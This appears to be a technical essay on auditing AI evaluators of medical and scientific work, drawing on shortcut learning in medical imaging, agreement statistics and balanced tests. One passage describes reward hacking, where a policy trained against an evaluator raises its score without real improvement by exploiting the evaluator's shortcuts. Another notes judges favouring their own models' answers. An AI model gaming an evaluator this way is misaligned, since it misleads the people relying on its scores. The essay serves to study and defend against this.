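# Auditing AI Evaluators of Expert Work: Lessons from Confounded Medical Imaging Models

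## Confounded imaging models and AI evaluators

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out of the chest. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a neural network that looks for pneumothorax on X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, because the network was partly recognising the treatment.

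Language models that grade medical answers make a comparable mistake. They tend to give the longer of two answers the higher score. *The Unreliable Judges* compares six such models with 71 human experts and finds that long answers kept their high scores even after being shuffled onto questions they did not answer.

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a drained one is usually harmless, so a network that relies on the chest drain to detect the condition performs worst on the patients who most need a diagnosis. Similarly, an AI evaluator that relies on length to grade answers performs worst when a correct answer is short or a wrong one is long and fluent.

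An AI evaluator is any model that scores or ranks work, which here means medical or scientific work by a person or another model. Auditing an evaluator means finding out what its scores depend on. Medical imaging researchers have audited their own models this way for years. Many of their methods require only a set of test cases and the model's scores on them, so they are easy to try on text, though they may not work there.

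### How an image classifier learns the wrong feature

To train an image classifier, developers collect scans labeled, in this case, "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The network takes a scan's pixels as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of pneumothorax. A formula called the loss compares that number with the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Over many passes through the data, training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the average loss.

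Under that procedure, a model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to the lungs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, patient demographics and hospital workflows among the sources of such patterns.

The chest drain example shows how strongly training can favor a shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) deliberately used training sets in which 75% of the scans with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax had none. Suppose that half of all the scans show the disease. A network that has learned nothing does best by answering 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that detects only the drain can answer 0.75 when there is one and 0.25 when there isn't, which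 lowers its average loss to 0.56. Because training reduces loss, it moves the network toward detecting drains, even if the network learns nothing about the disease itself.

A real network also picks up signs of the collapse and combines them with the drain. Suppose the lung alone makes pneumothorax twice as likely as not, and the two signs are independent. With a drain, the odds start at 3 to 1, the lung doubles them to 6 to 1, and the network outputs 86%. Without a drain, they start at 1 to 3 and end at 2 to 3, or 40%. With a cutoff at 50%, the network flags the treated patient but not the untreated one, although their lungs look identical.

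This depends on prevalence, the share of cases in a group that have the condition, which is 75% among the scans with a drain and 25% among the rest. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training fits a network's predictions to the prevalence in each such group by default. On this account, the network uses the drain because doing so lowers its training loss, and the drain does improve its accuracy on new patients with the same mix of drains and disease. Large pretrained image models have the same problem, since a drain that is visible in the image and correlated with the label is as useful to them as to any other network.

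A feature of this kind is a confounder, which correlates with the correct label in the data but is not what the label describes. A shortcut is a confounder that a model uses to produce its output. The literature uses these terms loosely (Müller and Berens also list "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior" as names for the same thing), but an auditor needs to distinguish them. Counting drains in a dataset can establish that the drain is a confounder, but showing that it is a shortcut requires testing the model.

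### Reading an AUC

Imaging papers usually summarize a model's performance with one number, the AUC. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Scan | Pneumothorax | Drain | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.4 |
| C | no (lung has re-expanded) | yes | 0.6 |
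| D | no | no | 0.2 |
| E | no | no | 0.1 |

Suppose scans A and B are positive and scans C, D and E are negative. A scores higher than all three negative scans, while B scores higher than D and E but lower than C. The positive scan therefore scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. That sounds respectable.

The wrongly ranked pair, B against C, is also the only pair in which just the patient without the diagnosis has a drain. The AUC is 0 on that pair and 1 on the pairs where drain and diagnosis agree (A against D and E). Kina and Petersen made the same split with real scans. One of their networks had an AUC of 0.995 where drain and diagnosis agreed and 0.23 where they disagreed. A value below 0.5 means the network usually ranks the wrong patient higher.

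The AUC also depends on the mix of cases. Adding a second drained pneumothorax, also with a score of 0.9, to the five scans raises the AUC to 0.89 (eight of nine pairs) with no change to the model. A test set full of treated patients therefore inflates the AUC of a model that detects the treatment.

### Three kinds of evaluator

Evaluators go by different names depending on who builds them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both score the quality of generated content. Both are prone to spurious correlations. Yet in Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of a paper's citations crossed from one research community to the other.

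**Reward models.** A reward model is a model trained on expert or user preferences to give an answer a single score, written r. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a note of which one a person preferred. The standard formula, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for such data, turns two scores into a probability:

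P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice, which is the same loss used for the image classifier. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. An auditor should compare scores within a question and be cautious about comparing them across questions.

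The chest drain arithmetic applies unchanged to reward models. Suppose clinicians chose the longer answer in three pairs out of four. A reward model that ignores everything except length can give the longer answer a bonus of 1.10 points. The formula then returns 0.75, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56, as in the chest drain example. If the trained model keeps that bonus, a shorter answer has to be more than 1.10 points better in content to win. More generally, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when many preferred answers share a high level of detail or a polite tone, the model may give those features more weight even on questions where they are irrelevant. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model in the standard way. On the hardest pairs of one benchmark, where surface cues are a poor guide, it picked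 the better answer only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert US physician and presents eight answers to a doctor's question, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranks all eight.

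Nobody trained these judges on the grades they are supposed to reproduce, so the calculation above does not apply to them directly, and the source of a shortcut is harder to identify. In earlier work that Ansari and colleagues cite, Wataoka and others found that judges favour text that is highly predictable to a language model more than human raters do. A model's own prose is presumably very predictable to it, which could explain why all eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

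**Rubric graders.** A rubric grader is a language model that decides, criterion by criterion, whether an answer meets a written list. When its decisions serve as a training reward, the usual word for it is verifier. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

rubric score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They assign a weight of 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one and 0.3 to an optional one. In an invented example, someone asks about sudden chest pain and breathlessness. The essential criterion is that the answer sends the person to emergency care. Naming pneumothorax as a possibility is an important criterion, and explaining its cause and describing its treatment are two optional ones. The weights add up to 2.3. A one-line answer that says to go to the emergency department scores 1.0/2.3, or 0.43.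 An answer that omits this advice but meets the other three criteria scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation, because easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer missed. Its version of the formula also has penalty criteria, with negative weights, for things an answer should avoid. Penalties lower the numerator but don't change the denominator, and the score is kept between 0 and 1. A penalty helps only if someone has written a criterion for the relevant error.

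Longer answers can score higher on a rubric even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 individual criteria. The grader agreed with the majority on 94.5% of them, while individual physicians agreed with a reference drawn from their colleagues 92.3% of the time. Scores still rose when the researchers prompted two models for more detailed answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Some of that increase is fair, since a longer answer may well contain more of what a doctor should say. But comparing a grader with physicians criterion by criterion, which is the usual evidence that a rubric grader works, cannot separate the fair part of the increase from the rest.

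### Where evaluators do their work

The most visible use of AI evaluators is in benchmarks. Having physicians mark thousands of answers from every new model would cost too much, and a recent review cited by Ansari and colleagues found that medical benchmarks increasingly rely on LLM judges, most often OpenAI's models. If the judge is biased, an unsafe model can rank first in a table that hospitals use to choose a model.

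Developers also use evaluators to train other models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, the evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Gunjal and colleagues did this with about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones, sampling 16 answers per prompt. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best method scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) than a policy trained on an LLM judge's plain 1-to-10 scores. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the benchmark, so a shortcut in that model would have raised both the rewards and the benchmark scores. The gain on a multiple-choice science test was smaller, at up to 7%, but is harder to attribute to such a shortcut.

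In science, AI evaluators have started to rate papers and ideas. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to rate submissions from 1 to 10 and rewards it for matching each paper's later citations, with about 50 citations counting as a 10. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of papers, treating the more cited paper as the better one, and then uses the judge as a reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. The two papers in each pair come from the same field and year, which removes two obvious confounders, but others remain. For example, a fashionable topic also attracts citations, and the judge can see the topic in the title.

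### What corresponds to what

| Medical imaging | AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Scan | Answer |
| Diagnosis | Expert grade |
| Hospital where the scan was taken | Source of the answer (the model or person who wrote it) |
| Chest drain | Length, format, confident tone |

Disease prevalence differs between hospitals, so a network that can tell from a marker or a scanner's texture where a scan was taken can use that to predict the diagnosis. Sources of answers similarly differ in how often their answers are good. If one model wrote most of the good answers in a dataset, an evaluator can do well by recognising that model's style. Removing the names doesn't prevent this. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study favoured their own models' answers without seeing any names, and adding the names slightly weakened the effect.

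The analogy with medical imaging is imperfect in a few ways, one of which helps the auditor: text is easier to edit than an X-ray. Removing a drain from an X-ray means repainting the lung behind it, which may leave traces of its own, whereas an answer only has to be rewritten. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pads some answers with elaboration that adds no facts and shortens others so that they lose content. This makes it possible to distinguish a judge that rewards length from one that rewards completeness. Liu and colleagues use simple substitution rules to change formatting, tone and wordiness. They acknowledge that these edits occasionally remove something useful, so the edited answers still need checking.

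An expert's grade is less reliable than a diagnosis. Imaging labels also contain errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the "abnormal" label in a public collection of bone and joint X-rays identified only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. But further examination can usually settle whether a lung has collapsed, whereas the correct grade for a clinical answer is often a matter of opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable people may disagree about the grade, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers and also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In a substantial share of the choices, the preferred answer was no safer than the rejected one, and surface features accounted for slightly more of the preferences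 than the safety ratings did.

That last comparison needs some caution because the surface features included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and completeness improves an answer's substance as well as its style. *The Unreliable Judges* also found no link between length and its human experts' scores. It is therefore unclear whether experts favor longer answers as AI evaluators do, and this may depend on whether they score answers one at a time or choose between two. An auditor has to check this for the experts used in the audit. If those experts do favor length, the confounder is part of the reference standard (the judgment that counts as correct in the audit), and an evaluator that copies them perfectly will pass even though it favors length too.

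Finally, a policy in training adapts its answers to the evaluator, whereas patients do not adapt to an imaging classifier. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Gehrmann traces it back to early text generators that were rewarded for sharing words with a reference text and learned to produce high-scoring text that was not fluent. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), medical policies trained with yes-or-no rubric scoring earned higher rewards but did worse on medical tests than policies that also lost credit for incorrect content. How often an imaging shortcut does harm depends on how often unusual patients happen to turn up, but training a policy against an evaluator is in effect a search for the evaluator's shortcuts. After enough training, the evaluator may be scoring kinds of answers that no test set contained.

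## Choosing the expert judgment to test against

An audit compares an evaluator's scores with a reference standard, so any error in the reference standard becomes an error in the audit. If an auditor tests an evaluator that is never wrong against a physician who is wrong 14% of the time, the evaluator will seem to be wrong 14% of the time. An evaluator that copies all of the physician's mistakes will get a perfect result.

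Medical imaging researchers ran into this problem with chest X-rays. They needed labels for hundreds of thousands of images, and the cheapest source was the report a radiologist had already written about each one.

### Labels mined from radiology reports

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its labels come from software that searched the radiology reports for keywords linked to each disease and for phrases that ruled it out. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked 50 images for each label by eye. A generous rule counted a label as right if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter rule was closer to everyday radiology. The table shows the percentage of labels that were right (the positive predictive value) next to the figures that the dataset's creators published.

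| Label | Published | Generous rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (lung tissue without air) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | none | 14% | 10% |

The creators had tested their software on a different collection, and their figures mainly show that the labels match the reports. But a radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that the patient's doctor already knows about, so even software that read every report perfectly would produce wrong labels. The emphysema label had a cruder error, because most of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease.

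The pneumothorax label looks reliable, but 80% of the images with that label contained a chest drain, and only 60% of the labels were right among the rest. The 60% figure is rough because it probably rests on about ten images. In a test that used these labels to check whether a network can recognise an untreated pneumothorax, perhaps four in ten of the supposed cases would show no pneumothorax, and a network that correctly rejected them would score lower.

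*VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a useful way to separate the two sources of error. A radiologist labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays, and the researchers compared those labels with labels from the images. An expert should rarely misread a report, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from what the report includes or omits. Where the radiologist was uncertain, the researchers computed the score twice, once counting every uncertain label as right and once counting them all as wrong. An auditor can do the same with experts who answer "not sure".

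The choice of labels can also change which model looks best. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected 650 X-rays with their reports from a hospital trust in Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without the reports, and separately labeled the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. When the researchers scored existing X-ray models against both sets of labels, the AUCs differed substantially and so did the rankings. For some conditions, the model that scored best against one set of labels failed against the other.

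The image labels, like the report labels, are an approximation of the truth. The radiologists who labeled the images did not know the patients' histories, which can influence a report for good reasons. All three studies also rely on a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray. A CT scan or a biopsy is stronger evidence, since it can reveal disease that an X-ray does not show. But doctors order these tests mostly for patients they already suspect of being ill, so a test set made up only of confirmed cases would have an unusual mix of patients.

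### How often physicians agree about an answer

Most medical answers can't be checked against a biopsy, so the reference standard is a physician's grade. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 patient consultations and their rubrics from HealthBench to Japanese medicine. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it judged whether one model's answer met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions.

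That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because two people who flip coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.512. With observed agreement of 75.6%, that implies chance agreement of (0.756 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 50%. This fits the final labels, which count 48% of the criteria as met. Two people who said "met" at random 48% of the time would agree with probability 0.48² + 0.52², which is also 50%. The physicians therefore agreed about 26 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 50.

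Kappa is misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The physicians in this study also reviewed the wording of the rubrics. They agreed on 93.7% of criteria, but kappa was close to zero because they approved about 97% of them. Two people who each approve 97% of criteria at random will agree about 94% of the time. There were too few rejected criteria to tell whether the physicians would reject the same ones, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. The test set should therefore include plenty of bad answers.

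Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positive verdicts. For the rubric reviews, this estimate is 6%, so AC1 would be about 0.93 on the same data that give a kappa near zero. The two measures nearly coincide when verdicts are evenly split but can differ widely when most verdicts are the same, so an AC1 from one study cannot be compared directly with a kappa from another.

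*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier task. In its benchmark, MedQADE, five language models filled in a single gap in each exam-style question. Ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, without discussing them. They could see the official answer, which presumably helped. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612.

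The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026). Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, applied 30 criteria per case to answers from 11 models on 250 Chinese cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. *ClinConsensus* reports agreement between the groups as an F1 score. For "met", this is twice the number of criteria that both groups marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two groups. The same calculation is done for "not met", and the two results are averaged. The score averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. If an evaluator makes more mistakes on one model's answers, an auditor should check whether physicians also disagree more about those answers before calling it bias.

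Many of these disagreements were about what counts as meeting a criterion. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and nearly fainted. A model's answer described the warning signs in general terms, but the criteria required specific thresholds for seeking emergency care and a warning against adjusting medication on one's own. Some physicians gave credit for the general advice and others did not. Agreeing on a written rule for such cases before grading starts is cheaper than hiring more physicians and would probably help more.

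### How AI evaluators compare with physicians

Two further studies compare physicians with rubric graders. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a physician panel and three graders apply 1,797 criteria to one model's answers in 200 real online consultations. They treat the panel as a single rater, so the study does not show how much the physicians agreed with each other. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) used two physicians and 292 criteria from 50 cases.

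| Study | Measure | Physicians with each other | AI evaluators with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | F1 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 |
| Philipp and colleagues | kappa | 0.709 (each against the other nine) | 0.327 to 0.694 |
| Zheng and colleagues | F1 | 0.772 | 0.759 to 0.826 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AC1 | not reported | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Yan and colleagues | F1 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

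The graders' and physicians' scores in the first row aren't directly comparable, although all nine graders score higher. Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with an adjudicated reference, in which a review had already settled the physicians' disagreements, but compared the physicians with each other. Against the adjudicated reference, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. That comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the reference. The study also includes an indirect check on 52 cases with published physician labels from the original HealthBench, where graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians scored 0.728 when compared with one another.

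Philipp and colleagues handle this better by comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine, so nobody's own vote counted in their favor. The physicians averaged 0.709, and the best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel. These scores are fair evidence that a good judge comes close to a typical physician on short exam answers, but we can infer little from them about long consultations.

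Rubric graders are also consistently stricter than physicians. In the ClinConsensus data, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two physician groups. Zhou and colleagues found that the physician panel scored responses 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall than the graders did, mostly because the physicians gave more credit on criteria that reward good content. All nine graders in the Japanese study also tended to be stricter than the physicians. These results don't show who is right, because the physicians may be giving credit for things the responses only imply.

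An LLM judge may do much worse without a rubric. Yan and colleagues found that such a judge's scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.26, compared with 0.54 for their rubric grader. They attribute the gap to the judge favoring length and missing safety hazards. But with only 50 cases, the 0.26 correlation is not reliably different from zero.

### Why agreement does not rule out a shortcut

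Suppose again that clinicians choose the longer of two answers in three pairs out of four. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer will agree with them on 75% of pairs. If the longer answer comes first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, almost exactly the kappa between the two physicians in the Japanese study. Choosing between answers is a different task from checking criteria, but an evaluator that only counts words could still agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other.

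An AI evaluator can agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still share their biases. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions and tested it on answers from models it had not seen in training. Its agreement score was 0.844 with one physician group and 0.808 with the other, although the groups scored only 0.772 with each other. This is possible because training on many physicians' decisions averages out their individual quirks but keeps what they have in common, including any shared preference for long or fluent answers.

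It is uncertain whether physicians share that liking, but a judge can agree closely with them and still show other suspicious behavior. Philipp and colleagues found that judges usually favored answers from their own model family. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that agreed most with the physicians, marked an older Gemini model's answers as correct at least 4 percentage points more often than judges from other families did. That comparison didn't use the physicians' grades, so the judges from other families could be the ones in error.

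Physicians and graders can also agree fully about a rubric that is wrong. Hisada and colleagues scored the same answers with their adapted rubrics and with a plain machine translation of the originals. The translated rubric for a case of acute chest pain required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 model answers earned those points, but 48 did when the criterion was changed to 119, the Japanese number. The original rubrics also had faults. One gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient skip or split doses of an antidepressant, and deducted 10 for much the same advice. Yet the overall ranking of 18 models was similar under the adapted and translated rubrics, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the reference standard is sound.

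### What to pay for

Adding physicians reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each physician is right about a criterion equally often and their mistakes are independent, agreement of 75.6% implies that each is right about 86% of the time. The majority verdict of three such physicians would be right about 95% of the time, and that of five about 98%. But mistakes caused by a shared preference are not independent. If all five physicians like long answers, the extra votes repeat the same error and make it look better supported.

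Hisada and colleagues allowed each physician 15 minutes to review a case of about 13 criteria and grade one answer. At that rate, two physicians would need 100 hours in total to audit 200 cases. Adding a third physician to every case would take another 50 hours, which is rarely worthwhile when most verdicts are undisputed. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each of 3,600 further questions and added another only when an answer had no majority. This happened for 15% of the answers, and the extra vote produced a majority for 92% of those. Two physicians, with a third to break ties, are a sensible default for most audits.

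Adjudication, in which a senior expert or a group reviews the disputed items and decides, takes more time per item than a third vote. It is worth the extra time when the audit depends on individual answers, such as when the auditor wants to show that an evaluator passed a dangerous answer. It matters less for comparing averages over hundreds of cases. The risk is that one person decides all the close calls, where a preference for style can most affect the verdict. The auditor should also keep the original verdicts, because the adjudicated ones no longer show how much the physicians disagreed. Fytas and colleagues saved effort on a second set of 735 X-rays by merging two radiologists' labels automatically. They checked the merging rule against the adjudicated labels from their first set.

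Blinding takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Physicians should not know which model or person wrote an answer, what the evaluator scored it, or what their colleagues decided. The reviewers in the Japanese study did not know whether a criterion came from a translation, a language model or a specialist. However, they graded the answers in the same session in which they revised the rubric, which saved reading time but meant they were not applying a finished rubric. Even with blinding, physicians may recognise a model by its style. Hiding the patient's history from a grader, as with the image-only X-ray labels, goes too far because a correct judgment may need that information.

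None of these measures removes a preference that all the experts share. For that, the auditor needs to test against something other than opinion, which can be a drug dose, a known contraindication or an emergency number in medicine, or a repeatable calculation or runnable code in science. Patient outcomes would be even better, but they take months to collect and depend on much besides the answer. Checking facts also takes expert time, and it covers only part of what makes an answer good. For example, it can't establish whether an explanation suits a frightened patient. Yan and colleagues automate part of the checking by having a language model compare doctors' advice with retrieved guidelines and research, and they discard any case with a contradiction. This takes less expert time, but the model makes mistakes of its own. A panel of other models that only votes on quality provides weaker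 evidence, because its members may share the evaluator's shortcuts.

Checkable facts are most valuable for testing the physicians themselves. The auditor can give them answers of different lengths that get the same facts right or contain the same planted error. If the physicians grade the longer answers higher for accuracy, they share the suspected preference for length, and their grades cannot show that an evaluator is free of it.

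## Listing suspected shortcuts and testing with them balanced

Once an auditor has expert grades, they can start looking for shortcuts. The most direct method is a balanced test, where a suspected confounder no longer predicts the correct label in the test set. A model that relied on the confounder does worse on this set, while one that ignored it should score about the same. The auditor has to identify a feature before balancing it, so the first step is to list suspected confounders.

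### Tracing how the data arose

Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans, though neither habit is visible in a knee. They had more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

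The explanation probably lies in where the X-rays came from. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) used the same public collection and found that a network could identify the clinical center that took an X-ray with over 95% accuracy. The centers also had different kinds of patients. If one center's patients drink more beer, a network that recognises the center can predict beer drinking better than chance without learning anything about knees. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' institution, reports that removing the obvious cues helped little because the networks then learned other hidden patterns, and that one could even learn the year of an X-ray.

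To find possible shortcuts, an auditor should trace how each case was created and labeled, and note anything in that process that might differ between good and bad cases.

| Stage | Suspects in imaging | Suspects for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Scanner, patient positioning, text on the image | Which model wrote the answer, its length, headings and bullet points |
| Workflow | Order priority, department, waiting time | Named source, position in the prompt, which expert graded it |
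| Treatment | Chest drain | Traces left after the verdict, such as the final formatting of an accepted paper |
| Labelling | Keywords in the radiologist's report | Refusal phrases, wording copied from the rubric |
| Population | Age, sex, the hospital's mix of patients | Specialty, difficulty and language of the question |

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives positioning and text annotations as typical examples of the first row, and recommends analysing the data before building a model. It also warns that adding data does not necessarily help. More scans from the same hospitals usually bring more of the same confounders.

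The treatment row is easy to overlook in text. A chest drain appears on an X-ray because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and documents contain similar traces of earlier judgments. A manuscript may state that it is under review at a conference, as *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) does, whereas the published version usually names the venue that accepted it. Accepted papers may also thank their reviewers or contain experiments that the reviewers asked for. An evaluator meant to judge a paper's quality could instead infer the decision from these traces. The auditor should use the version that existed before the decision and, in medicine, avoid answers that someone corrected after a complaint.

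Refusal phrases can become a shortcut because of the labelling rules. If graders had to prefer a refusal whenever a request was harmful, "I'm sorry, but I can't" will be correlated with high grades in that data. An evaluator that has learned this correlation may reward an answer that refuses to give a doctor a routine dose. Named sources also belong on the list of suspected shortcuts. Testing whether a prestigious name raises the score requires changing only the name.

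For each suspected shortcut, the auditor should count how often it occurs in good answers and in bad ones. A shortcut that is equally common in both can't have inflated the evaluator's accuracy on this test set, but it should stay on the list. Imaging researchers usually have their network's training data, but an auditor of an LLM judge almost never does, and the judge may have learned to score answers with bullet points higher from text that the auditor will never see.

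### Searching for suspects automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to list suspected shortcuts. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. A second model checks that the code matches the description, and the program discards near-duplicates. The program then runs each remaining pattern on every example and keeps those whose association with a label is statistically significant, after correcting for the number of patterns tried, and appears again in held-out data. A full run on 5,000 examples, including later steps that test a model, cost under $10 in fees.

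They applied the search to RewardBench 2, a public test set with six subsets for evaluating reward models. In the Focus subset, 82% of the answers with more than 300 words were "rejected", meaning that the benchmark counts them as worse than an alternative. That is odds of 4.6 to 1. The odds ratio between longer and shorter answers was 6.39, so the odds for shorter answers were 4.6/6.39, or 0.71 to 1, which means about 42% of them were rejected.

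| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Preferred | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
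| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.83 | 47% |
| Factuality | Words such as "renowned" or "famous" | Rejected | 1.56 | 80% |
| Ties | Much longer than the question | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases. That goes too far, because they tested no reward model on this data, and the numbers describe only the test set. In Focus, the long answers are mostly the bad ones, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about length. A reward model that scores long answers higher would do poorly there, and one that scores them lower would do well for the wrong reason.

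The opener in the Math subset is a more likely shortcut than the refusal phrase, even though the refusal phrase has the largest odds ratio. Refusing to hand over personal information is presumably the right response, so the refusal phrase is close to what the label measures. But promising to work step by step doesn't make a solution correct. The opener may simply be a habit of a model that wrote many of the correct solutions.

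A strong association in the data may also have no effect on a model. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the whole procedure on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was an absolute word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Editing it out had no reliable effect on either BERT or RoBERTa, two small language models, though a test with only 27 edited examples could have missed a modest effect. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not use. An auditor who finds confounders by automatic search therefore still has to find out which ones the evaluator uses as shortcuts.

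### Why a readable feature may go unused

Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look for possible shortcuts with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as which scanner was used, from the frozen model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the model has encoded the feature, which it must do to use the feature as a shortcut. But the model may encode the feature without using it.

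Suppose the last layer of a reward model receives two numbers for each answer, c for correctness and f for the amount of formatting, and computes the score r = 3c + 0f. A probe on the layer's input could use f to identify every formatted answer, even though formatting doesn't affect the score. If the formula were r = 3c + 2f, the probe would be just as accurate, but each unit of formatting would add 2 to the score. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model uses formatting as a shortcut, because that depends on the weight the layer gives f.

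*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* compares those weights directly. Its network looks at fetal ultrasound images and decides which of four standard views each one shows, with 95.8% accuracy. A probe on the frozen network identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.914. The researchers then took the weights that raise the network's score for a view, such as the femur, and the weights that raise the probe's score for a scanner, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

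similarity = (w · v) / (length of w × length of v)

A value of 1 means the two sets of weights respond to the same features, and 0 means they share none. The similarities between views and scanners were low, so the network apparently made little use of the scanner, even though the scanner could be identified from its internals.

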